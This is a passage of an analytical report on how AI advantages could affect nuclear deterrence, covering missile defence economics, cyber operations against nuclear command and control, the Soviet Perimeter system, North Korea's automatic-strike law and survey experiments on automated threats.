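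Guetlein has said he will abandon the space interceptors if they prove too expensive. Democrats, who have questioned the interceptors' cost and the need for them, take control of Congress in January 2027. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, also lists the programme's close association with Trump among the dangers to it. So for the next few years, North Korea mainly has to get past an improved version of the ground-based defence.

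### What an AI lead could change

AI could shorten the release time. A 2003 study by the American Physical Society assumed that clouds would hide a solid-fuelled missile for its first 30 seconds, and that the defender would need another 15 seconds to work out where it was going. Faster software can shorten only those last 15 seconds. Cutting them to almost nothing would reduce the release time from 45 seconds to 30 and shrink the constellation needed against North Korea by 38 per cent. A release time of 15 seconds would also require sensors that detect the missile sooner.

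At 15 seconds, people would have almost no time to decide. Lair and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch. An opponent could also use up the system's interceptors before a war began by firing cheap research rockets that look like missiles to an infrared sensor.

In midcourse, AI might be more valuable for telling warheads from decoys. Suppose each of the 11 North Korean missiles released nine decoys indistinguishable from its warhead. The 44 interceptors would face 110 objects and could shoot at only two in five of them. Each warhead would have a 22 per cent chance of being hit, and between eight and nine of the 11 would probably get through. If software could pick out the warheads perfectly, the defence could again fire four interceptors at each one.

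A classifier needs a physical difference to tell decoys from warheads, but in space a light balloon can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. Pimpale suggests using lasers to create a difference. A short pulse burns off a little of an object's surface, and the vapour pushes a light decoy slightly off course but barely moves a warhead. Pimpale considers this use of lasers promising because it takes much less energy than destroying the warhead. No country is known to have a working system.

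The larger argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is about cost. Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, and so reverse the cost-exchange ratio between interceptors and missiles. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, the defender has to outspend the attacker to keep up. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the defender can buy more interceptors.

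His evidence includes the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales, administration and other overheads make up 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for making and launching the products. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require making and launching costs to fall by 70 to 80 per cent.

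Pimpale's partial answer is that manufacturing costs include engineers' salaries and components bought from other firms, whose prices also cover research. His example is the star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing and can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. If components made up half of the manufacturing cost and also became three times cheaper, the overall cost would fall by a factor of three to five. However, some research spending goes on fuel, test sites and hardware, which AI cannot supply for free. A constellation of 100,000 interceptors would also spread research costs so thinly that eliminating those costs would save little on each one.

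His estimate for ground-based interceptors is even bolder, with the price falling from $70 million to about $3 million. But he thinks a company like SpaceX could already build one for about a quarter of the current price without advanced AI, so much of the saving would come from changing the contractor. Each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for materials and manual labour. With the silo included, the price would fall from $91 million to $24 million, a factor of about four, though it would fall further if several interceptors could share a silo.

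Pimpale estimates that 100,000 space-based interceptors would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch. To show why this price matters, the next table gives the cost of the additional satellites the United States would need if an opponent added one missile at the same site, using the absentee ratios for a 30-second release.

| Added missile | Extra satellites | At Pimpale's $0.2m each | At Lair and colleagues' $4.3m | At CBO's $22m |
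|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean, 289 s burn | 103 | $21m | $440m | $2.3bn |
| Chinese silo missile, 190 s burn | 248 | $50m | $1.1bn | $5.5bn |
| North Korean, 100 s burn | 1,412 | $280m | $6.1bn | $31bn |

At Pimpale's price, the defender could roughly afford to keep up as an attacker added slow missiles, which probably cost tens of millions of dollars each, but at CBO's price it would fall far behind. Cutting CBO's figure to a third would still leave it at about $7 million per satellite, more than thirty times what Pimpale assumes. So the claim that AI will reverse the cost-exchange ratio depends on much larger savings in manufacturing and launch than the companies' accounts support. AI might still reverse the ratio if it also transformed factories, but Pimpale says his forecast does not rely on better robots.

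Smaller savings would still matter against North Korea. If CBO's space layer cost a third as much, the United States would pay about $12 billion a year for it, out of a defence budget of more than $800 billion. It could afford that to stop ten missiles, and it would have fewer to intercept if it had already destroyed most of them on the ground.

### Getting past the shield

An opponent would have time to respond. Pimpale expects construction to take three to five years and accepts that nobody could hide thousands of interceptors in orbit.

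**Faster-burning missiles** are the most effective counter to space-based interceptors. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that a solid-fuelled missile with a 100-second burn would need to be only about 5 per cent heavier than an ordinary one. An early American study of missile defence reportedly found that the burn could be cut to as little as 60 seconds with the loss of less than a fifth of the payload. The United States would need about 13,700 interceptors against four such missiles, even with a fully automatic 15-second release. The burn-time estimates concerned the Soviet Union, however, and North Korea might take many years to match them. It would also have to fit a warhead into the smaller payload.

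Saturating the defence requires less engineering. North Korea could build more missiles, leave some of them unarmed, and fire many at once from the same place. Russia and China can put several warheads on each missile and give each warhead its own small engine, so that it can leave as soon as the main engines stop instead of waiting for a shared carrier to release it. Russia tested this in 2017. It removes the extra 100 seconds that the cheap constellation against Russian missiles relied on, but it doesn't help against an interceptor that arrives while the main engines are still burning.

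**Attacks on the satellites** exploit their predictable paths. A 1990 study by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles at about one-fortieth of the satellites' cost. Russia and China have both tested such weapons, though Lair and colleagues think these are far more expensive than the ones in the study. Both countries also have lasers that can dazzle a satellite's sensors. An attacker that opened a gap in the constellation would have to use it before other satellites moved in.

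Detonating a nuclear weapon in orbit would be easier for North Korea than hitting satellites one by one. The explosion would damage satellites within line of sight at once, and others more slowly by adding radiation to the belts around the earth. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables many interceptors. At a party congress in February 2026, North Korea announced that it would develop "special assets" for attacking satellites, and Lair and colleagues would not be surprised if these included a nuclear weapon. Using one would harm every country with satellites in low orbit, including China, but a North Korean government already retaliating for a nuclear attack would have little reason to care.

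Some weapons can avoid certain defences by taking other routes. Vladimir Putin has suggested that the Sarmat missile could fly over the South Pole, away from American radars, which mostly face north. This would make midcourse defence harder but would not affect boost-phase interceptors, which attack over the launch site. Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, and its nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, never enter space, so orbiting interceptors cannot hit them. Pimpale thinks that ordinary air defences could shoot down the cruise missile, and that sonar and torpedoes near coastal cities could counter Poseidon.

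North Korea has a simpler alternative, which is to threaten American allies and bases in its region instead of the United States itself. Seoul is within range of its artillery, and its shorter-range missiles can reach South Korea, Japan and the American bases there, none of which Golden Dome would protect. Iran had to aim at American allies because its missiles could not reach the United States, and North Korea could do the same with nuclear weapons. This threat is somewhat less certain to deter Washington, which might value an allied city less than an American one.

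North Korea does not need good odds of hitting an American city to deter an invasion or an attempt to overthrow its government. Even if a better missile shield cut the chance of losing a city to 5 per cent, the benefit of removing Kim Jong Un would have to exceed a twentieth of the harm of losing that city to justify the risk. The threat of nuclear retaliation is much less credible against sanctions or a limited airstrike.

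Deterrence here depends on how well American leaders believe the shield works, even if they are wrong. A president who mistook the 97 per cent figure for the chance of stopping a whole attack would put the risk of disaster from 11 missiles at 3 per cent, when the calculation above gives 37 per cent. The error could be larger if AI made the system perform better in tests than it would against unfamiliar decoys. North Korea might then fail to deter an attack even though it could still retaliate.

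## Cyber operations against nuclear command and control

An attacker that kept the launch order from reaching a state's missiles would not have to stop them one by one, as a missile shield does. The order passes through the state's nuclear command and control, the sensors, networks, people and procedures that carry warnings to leaders and orders to weapons. In the earlier model, such an attack would raise c, the chance of a common-cause failure.

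### From warning to launch

The process begins when satellites and radars detect incoming missiles. Officers judge whether the attack is real and alert the country's leaders, who decide how to respond. The leaders' order then goes out by several routes, such as cable, radio and satellite. Finally, the crews authenticate the order by checking that it came from someone entitled to give it.

Crews must be able to fire whenever they receive a genuine order, and must never fire without one. Strict checks make a false order less likely to work, but also give an attacker one more way to block a real order.

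An attacker trying to destroy 20 mobile launchers scattered across a mountain range has to find each one. But all 20 crews wait for an order from the same few people, so a failure in the network that carries the order could disable all the launchers at once. Such a network usually consists of many systems. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and control. Having many systems provides backups, but it also gives an intruder more places to start.

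Officials have worried about these networks for decades. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, cite a declassified history in which an American task group in 1979 called the warning and communications systems "fragile". The same history describes false alarms caused by faulty computer parts, loose circuits and a training tape loaded into the live system. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that an attacker could in principle cause such failures on purpose. They add that operators noticed and corrected these mistakes, so a real attack would be much harder than reproducing one of them.

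Disabling a nuclear command-and-control network would achieve little by itself, because the victim would repair it and might then retaliate. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, thinks a permanent "kill switch" is fanciful and that an attacker could at best hope for a "pause button". The attacker would have to destroy the victim's nuclear weapons during the pause, and the victim's systems would probably recover at different times.

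A pause in command and control threatens some nuclear forces much more than others. If China planned to launch its silo missiles on warning, it would have at most half an hour to do so, and a 20-minute delay could mean losing the missiles. A submarine crew at sea could wait days for the order. An attacker that wanted to invade the country or overthrow its government would need the pause to last for weeks, unless it destroyed the weapons in the meantime.

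### The attempt to sabotage North Korean missile tests

The best-known reported case involves missiles, not the command network behind them. According to The Irish Times' *America’s secret ‘cyberwar’ against North Korean missiles*, which reprints a New York Times investigation from March 2017, President Barack Obama ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. He wanted a better way to stop missiles because American interceptors had failed 56 per cent of their flight tests. The Pentagon called the approach "left of launch" because it takes effect before or just as a missile lifts off. The New York Times agreed to withhold the details, so outsiders cannot check how the operations worked.

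The main evidence that the cyber operations worked was the record of the Musudan, a missile that could reach the American base at Guam. CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)* lists eight launches in 2016, seven of which failed. But North Korea's other missiles did well in the same period. In *Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea’s Missiles?*, Lewis (2017) used a colleague's database to count every launch since 2014. The table combines his count with figures from The Asia Business Daily's *76% Success Rate North Missile... Where Did It Get the Technology From?* and from CSIS.

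| North Korean launches | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1984 to October 2022 | 156 of 204 | 76% |
| All, 2014 | 19 of 19 | 100% |
| All, 2014 to April 2017 | 51 of 66 | 77% |
| Musudan, 2016 | 1 of 8 | 13% |

North Korea's success rate in the three years after Obama's order was about the same as its long-term average. Lewis found that 12 of the 15 failures involved four new designs, and engineers expect new designs to fail more often. Nine of the first ten launches of the American Redstone rocket also failed, but it later became dependable enough to carry the first American into space.

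North Korea also tested the Musudan in a way that made failure likely. CSIS reports that the army had deployed the missile untested in the early 2000s. The first test failed on 15 April 2016, and North Korea tried again on 27 and 28 April. 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016) explains that engineers need at least several months to find out why a rocket failed, and that repeating the test sooner almost guarantees more failures. After the first American Vanguard satellite launch failed, the United States made six launches about a month apart, and only one succeeded.

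How strongly the Musudan's record suggests sabotage depends on how often such a missile would fail without it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea’s missile program shaken* cites experts who say that 5 to 10 per cent of development flights normally go wrong. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the chance of at least seven failures in eight launches would be less than one in a million, and sabotage would be a natural explanation. If a rushed and untested design fails four times out of five, the chance is about 50 per cent, and the record needs no special explanation. The Redstone and Vanguard launches suggest that the higher rate is more realistic.

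The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that even people inside US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency found it nearly impossible to tell whether they had caused any particular missile failure, because the wreckage usually fell into the sea. John Schilling, an expert on North Korean rockets, said that nothing yet pointed specifically to a cyberattack and that the missiles' imported parts would be an easier target. A hidden defect in a part that every missile uses would also be a common-cause failure.

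If the operations did cause some failures, they did not delay North Korea for long. Their supporters claimed the operations had added several years to the time North Korea would need to build a missile that could reach American cities. But in May 2017 a new missile, the Hwasong-12, rose to about 2,100 kilometres, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and in July North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile. 38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches, a Missile Sub Reveal* (2026) reports that North Korea had unveiled a new solid-fuelled intercontinental missile by the end of 2025.

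Sabotage that ruins most missiles one at a time would not disarm even a small arsenal. If each of 20 missiles independently had the Musudan's seven-in-eight chance of failing, there would still be a 93 per cent chance that at least one worked. To be safe from retaliation, the attacker would need a flaw that disabled nearly all the missiles at once.

### Why the attacker has to keep its advantage secret

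The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because an enemy who saw them still could not stop them all. A cyber break-in, by contrast, loses most of its value once the victim knows about it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

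Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are far better for winning a war than for threatening one. Suppose an AI leader threatened to silence a rival's command network unless the rival gave way. The rival would have no reason to believe a vague threat, and a threat detailed enough to be convincing would reveal what to repair. So the leader has to keep its advantage secret, and the rival goes on relying on a deterrent that may no longer work.

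The earlier model shows how this can lead to war between two governments that both calculate correctly from what they know. Suppose retaliation would do five times as much damage as the attacker would gain, so that any chance of retaliation above 20 per cent should deter an attack. The victim believes its chance of retaliating is 64 per cent and refuses to back down in a crisis. The attacker has secretly broken into the victim's network and puts the chance at 10 per cent, so it has no reason to back down either. If the victim had known the true figure, it would probably have compromised.

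Gartzke and Lindsay work out how the outcome of a crisis depends on whether an attacker has compromised the victim's network and on what the victim notices. The table gives their results in plainer words.

| What the victim notices | Network is sound | Network is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War is more likely, because the victim is overconfident |
| An intrusion it cannot fix | The rival can bluff, or the victim may fire early | The attacker can briefly coerce the victim, or the victim may fire early |
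| An intrusion it believes it has fixed | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

An attacker could still use a cyber advantage to coerce if it had planted something in the victim's network that the victim could not remove in time. It could reveal the implant and demand concessions. But the victim could go back on the deal once it had repaired the network, so the attacker would have to act quickly or back the threat with visible military forces.

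Gartzke and Lindsay consider a strong state facing a weak one, such as the United States facing North Korea, the most dangerous combination. The strong state is most likely to get into its opponent's command and control unnoticed, and the opponent's small arsenal makes it more tempting to try. A wider gap in AI would put more pairs of states in this position. Gartzke and Lindsay still describe the overall danger as a slight increase in a very small risk, which matters because the harm would be so great.

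Their argument is weaker where they assume the attacker knows it has succeeded. Acton points out that an attacker usually cannot test malware aimed at a particular network beforehand, because using it would reveal it. Simulations are only as good as the attacker's intelligence about the target. A president told that a secret operation had cut the chance of retaliation to 10 per cent would have good reason to doubt the number. That doubt should make a deliberate attack less likely, although it would not correct the victim's overconfidence.

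### When spying looks like an attack

An intruder who only wants to read messages may enter a network the same way as one who wants to block them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that the network's operator often cannot tell which it is. Analyzing malware takes time, and in a crisis leaders may have to decide before the analysts finish. Acton argues that even if the malware can only spy, the victim cannot be confident that the same opening won't be used for an attack until the victim has found and closed it.

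A state may spy on a rival's nuclear network for defensive reasons. The United States, for example, might want to check that China was not preparing to fire. But if China discovered the intrusion during a war over Taiwan, it would learn that some of its protections had failed, and might fear that an attack on its missiles was coming. It could respond by dispersing its launchers, issuing nuclear threats or, at worst, using a nuclear weapon while it still could.

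Acton describes two other ways for a state to make this mistake. Malware meant for conventional forces could spread into nuclear systems, especially where both use the same satellites or communications. A state could also blame the wrong intruder. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke said the government "assumed" that Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

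Because a good cyberattack may leave no trace, a government that believes its rival is very skilled may mistake the failure of an old component for an attack. A false radar warning is disproved when no missiles arrive, but no comparable event proves that a network hasn't been compromised.

A frightened victim might not escalate. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that learning of a weakness might instead persuade it to compromise, and *Hacking Nuclear Stability* finds that research has not yet established which reaction is more likely. Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) warned that attacks on North Korean missiles, or even a bluff about such attacks, could push the country to fire its missiles before losing them. Kim Jong Un reportedly suspected sabotage, but he responded with a hunt for spies, better protection and new missiles. This is mildly reassuring,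 although the reported American operations disrupted peacetime tests, when he had no reason to expect an imminent attack.

### What AI changes

Breaking into a network requires finding a flaw, writing software that exploits it, moving through the network undetected and working out what its machines do. Few people are good at this, and even a large intelligence agency can pursue only a limited number of difficult targets at once. AI systems that can do the work would let a leading state run thousands of attempts in parallel.

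Shanahan considers it highly likely that armed forces will eventually adopt AI agents, which can act across several systems and networks with little or no human direction. An attacker with capable agents would lose less when a victim discovered an intrusion. Stuxnet took years to build, but if AI could prepare a replacement in weeks, an AI leader could reveal one break-in as a threat and keep others in reserve. A cyber advantage would then be more useful for coercion than Gartzke and Lindsay expected.

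Skill at breaking into ordinary networks would not be enough to disable a nuclear command network. Companies use widely available software, much of it publicly documented, and connect most of their computers to the internet, but a military network may run on custom equipment with no public documentation or outside connection. Lindsay (2019) wrote that the difficulty of gaining covert control over such networks "cannot be overstated". An AI system can also fail many times in a simulation without consequence, whereas one clumsy attempt on a real network could alert the victim.

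AI could help an attacker build a more realistic model of the target to practise on, but the model would still leave out whatever the attacker's spies had missed. AI may therefore raise an attacker's chance of getting into the network before it raises their confidence that the whole network will fail at the right moment.

Espionage does not require that confidence. If a state records where its mobile launchers are, an intruder who reads those records can locate the launchers without the satellite search described earlier. In the model, this lowers s, each weapon's chance of surviving, but does not change c. AI is well suited to this work because it can sort through far more stolen data than human analysts can.

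AI could also make false alarms more likely even if nobody attacks. A Chinese officer whose warning screen goes blank might normally suspect a broken part. But an officer who believes that American AI can break into almost any network may think an attack is more likely.

### Protecting the order to retaliate

The most direct protection is to send the order by several routes that do not share weaknesses. Suppose an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of blocking each of four routes. If the routes are independent, the attacker has a 24 per cent chance of blocking all four. If they all run the same software, a single flaw could block them together, and the chance could be as high as 70 per cent. With the 20 weapons of the first example, and assuming the leaders order retaliation, the chance that at least one weapon arrives would be about 49 per cent with independent routes, but could be as low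 as 19 per cent with shared software. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore recommend that states use a variety of components and let rivals know that they have backups, since a backup cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know about it.

Old hardware offers some protection against remote intruders. Gartzke and Lindsay cite a report from 2004 that Russia still used punch cards in part of its network. But old equipment may lack modern safeguards. It also breaks down more often, and officers might mistake a breakdown for an attack. In 2015 the head of American nuclear forces told Congress that the risk of failure was growing as key parts of the network aged.

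Isolating the network from all others also helps, but Acton warns that it does not give complete protection, because supplies and updates still have to come from outside. Every nuclear state except Britain also has weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and these can connect its nuclear network to its ordinary military ones. Russian experts disagree about how well isolation protects Russia's command systems. Three wrote that the systems were probably not vulnerable because they were isolated, while a fourth called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among the new non-nuclear threats.

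A state can also use AI to search its own network for flaws. It has some advantages over an attacker, because it owns the designs, can test the real equipment and doesn't have to hide. But it also has to fix the flaws it finds, and replacing a component in a system that must never be switched off can take years. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. A weaker state may also have to search with weaker AI.

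Putting AI inside the command network is riskier than using it to inspect the network. Shanahan, a retired American general, knows of no evidence that any state intends to do this directly, but he expects AI to spread into the intelligence and planning systems that feed the network. An AI error in those systems could reach leaders without them knowing its source. An opponent could also try to cause such errors, for instance with a faked recording of a leader's voice.

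Some information is safest if nobody stores it. Only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol know where it is, so an intruder in the command network cannot find out. Acton suggests that states which track their mobile launchers after dispersal should consider stopping. However, commanders would then have less control over the launchers and might not know which had survived.

A government can also authorise lower-ranking officers to launch nuclear weapons if they lose contact with it. An attacker then gains much less by cutting the network, but more people are able to start a nuclear war, and a crew might mistake a radio failure for a sign that its capital has been destroyed. Automating the launch would address the same problem but has its own dangers. A state that fears hackers could also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, in case an intruder jammed them.

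Britain prepares for the loss of its government with sealed orders. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, and the crew keeps it in a safe on board. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. These "letters of last resort" are secret, but published accounts list the options as retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander or placing the submarine under an ally's command.

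Malware cannot alter the prime minister's handwritten letter of last resort aboard each British missile submarine, and as far as is publicly known, the crews do not need a code from London to fire. An attacker that destroyed London and every transmitter in Britain could still be struck by the submarine at sea, and it would not know whether the letter ordered retaliation. If it gave the submarine a 50 per cent chance of surviving and the letter a 50 per cent chance of ordering retaliation, it would put the risk of losing several cities at 25 per cent, provided the missiles could penetrate its defences.

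Britain's letters of last resort work less well against an attack on communications alone. A commander who hears nothing from home has to work out whether Britain has been destroyed or its transmitters have failed, and a skilled intruder could make the two look alike. Waiting and checking other broadcasts reduce the danger of firing by mistake, and a submarine has time to do both. But if the prime minister is alive and cut off from the submarine, the letter does not apply, so Britain could be unable to answer a smaller nuclear attack until it restored contact.

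## Automated launch and whether a threat is believed

A rival that expects a British submarine to survive an attack still has to guess whether the prime minister's sealed letter orders the crew to retaliate. Every threat of retaliation leaves some doubt of this kind. In the earlier model, w is the chance that the victim's leaders order retaliation. Better submarines, silos or radios do little to raise w, but a government can try to raise it by running risks it does not fully control or by letting a machine decide.

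### What nuclear threats fail to deter

Nuclear threats protect a state's own territory much better than its distant interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion did not endanger the United States' survival, so few would have believed that Washington would risk a Russian nuclear strike over it. Nuclear powers generally keep such proxy wars conventional, and the side with the stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win.

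An AI leader could therefore gain much without disabling its rivals' nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib think it might fight proxy wars freely but stay away from the territory of nuclear-armed states. If China led in AI, the United States could still deter an invasion of its territory, but a threat of nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea would be hard to believe. Wars might become more common without all-out nuclear war becoming much more likely.

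The leader could also advance in small steps. Suppose nuclear retaliation would do it 1,000 units of harm and a disputed sea is worth 100 units to it. A 10 per cent chance of retaliation would deter it from seizing the whole sea at once. If it took the sea one reef at a time, in 20 steps worth 5 units each, a chance of only 0.5 per cent would deter each step. But a government that decides calmly will not destroy itself over a single reef. If the leader is sure of this, it puts the chance of retaliation at zero and takes the reef.

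### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's solution was for a state to threaten actions that might lead to nuclear war even if nobody wants one, such as putting its forces on alert or sending ships into a crowded strait. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader that would never believe a threat of deliberate retaliation over a reef might well believe there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the crisis escalates out of control.

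Both sides share this risk, so the crisis becomes a test of which side will accept more of it. A government should tolerate a risk no greater than the value of what is at stake divided by the damage it would expect from a nuclear war. Suppose a weaker state values a disputed region at 10 per cent of that damage and the AI leader values it at 2 per cent. As the risk rises, the leader should give way first. A missile shield that halved the leader's expected damage would raise its limit only to 4 per cent. But a shield that cut the damage to a tenth would raise the limit to 20 per cent, and the weaker state would have to back down.

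Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Governments have few ways of doing the same. They can make public threats, raise their alert level or let junior commanders launch. But Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that in each case a person still has to decide to fire. A computer programmed to launch would do so even if the launch was suicidal.

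Some scholars doubt that any nuclear threat works beyond self-defence. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence of successful nuclear blackmail in statistics or case studies. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the incursion, but India fought back.

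### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the American nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair (1993) described the launches as an exercise of Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a secret system for retaliating after an attack had killed the Soviet leadership.

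According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Perimeter worked in several steps once someone had activated it:

1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

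According to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts also describe rockets that would then carry the launch order to the surviving forces. This would explain the two launches in 1984, if the first missile broadcast the order and the second launched in response.

Experts still disagree about how much control Perimeter left to people. Blair wrote in 1993 that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 Wired investigation, describes one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. If that account is right, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but not the launch, and he could have refused. Horowitz notes that experts also dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. Some form of it may still be running in Russia.

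The United States dealt with the same fear differently. Blair (2014) writes that successive presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders, used to strict central control, would not delegate this authority in advance, so they dug deep bunkers and built Perimeter.

Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. The WarfareSims blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes Wired's interviews with two Russians who said the system was meant to restrain hotheads in Moscow. Leaders who were sure that retaliation would follow even if they died could wait to see whether a warning was real. This is a serious argument for automation, because the usual alternative, launch on warning, forces leaders to decide in a hurry.

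But Perimeter could not have made the threat of retaliation more believable at the time, because the Soviet Union kept the system secret from the United States, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and nukes will lead our autonomous doomsday* notes. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the same mistake leads to the end of the world, because the Soviet Union has built an automatic doomsday machine but not yet announced it.

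### North Korea's public version

North Korea, by contrast, has announced its threat. A law it passed in September 2022 lets only Kim Jong Un decide to use nuclear weapons, but if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

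A person, rather than a computer, could still order strikes that are launched "automatically". Ankit Panda, an expert on North Korea's nuclear forces, said the wording may mean that a designated senior official would authorise the strikes if Kim died, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* compares the clause to Perimeter, but expects North Korea to try to build such a system only in the long term.

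The law is clearly meant to make killing Kim less attractive. In the earlier example of 20 weapons and a 10 per cent risk of common-cause failure, suppose an attacker thinks that killing Kim first would cut the chance of a launch order to 20 per cent. The attacker would then put the overall chance of retaliation at about 12 per cent. If the law persuaded it that the chance of an order was still 60 per cent, its estimate would rise to about 35 per cent. The damage needed to deter the attacker would then fall from almost nine times its gain to about three times.

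Events in 2026 made the problem more urgent for Kim. In IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*, the Korea specialist Andrei Lankov says that North Korea's leaders "must now be terrified" after seeing how quickly the United States and Israel killed most of Iran's leadership. North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and published the full text in November. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reports that this was the first time it had published the full text. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the use of nuclear weapons to their headquarters. The automatic strike wording that IBTimes UK quotes as part of this revision matches the 2022 nuclear policy law. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* also attributes the wording to that law, despite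 its headline.

The law's trigger includes non-nuclear attacks. A conventional strike on a headquarters would count, and a cyberattack on the command network might. This helps deter an AI leader that hopes to paralyse North Korea without nuclear weapons, but it is dangerous because North Korea might mistake spying on the network for an attack.

### The Estonia experiment

No government is known to have used an automated system to back up a threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

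In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch; in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

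The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 others and dropped the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because that statement might have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz showed both versions, in random order, to 117 members of Parliament. The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with leaving the decision to Putin.

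| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of a Russian nuclear strike | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant change |

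There is strong evidence that automation makes a threat more believable to the public. If automation made no difference, a gap of 12.3 points or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand studies, and the second study also found an increase. The effect on willingness to back down is less certain. In the first study, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. But overall support for crossing it stayed between 42 and 47 per cent, and the second study found no significant effect.

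The 9-point gap among MPs amounts to only ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz report a p-value of about .02, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty. The true effect could be anywhere from about 1 point to about 17 by the usual two-sided calculation. They also asked MPs three main questions, and if these were unrelated, the chance of at least one giving such a result by luck would be about 6 per cent.

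Oddly, automation made MPs more cautious without making them think a strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. MPs may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from something so unusual. Neither explanation has been tested directly. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their later summary for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This is true of the first study, but it leaves out the mixed results of the other two.

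A hypothetical scenario can show whether people treat two threats differently when everything else is the same, which is useful here because there are no historical cases to compare. But a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, with secret briefings, allies to consult and lives at stake. The scenario also removed the main practical difficulty by telling respondents that the system was definitely switched on. And the threat it described came from an invader trying to keep others out, whereas a weaker state defending itself would probably be easier to believe from the start.

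### False alarms, hackers and bluffs

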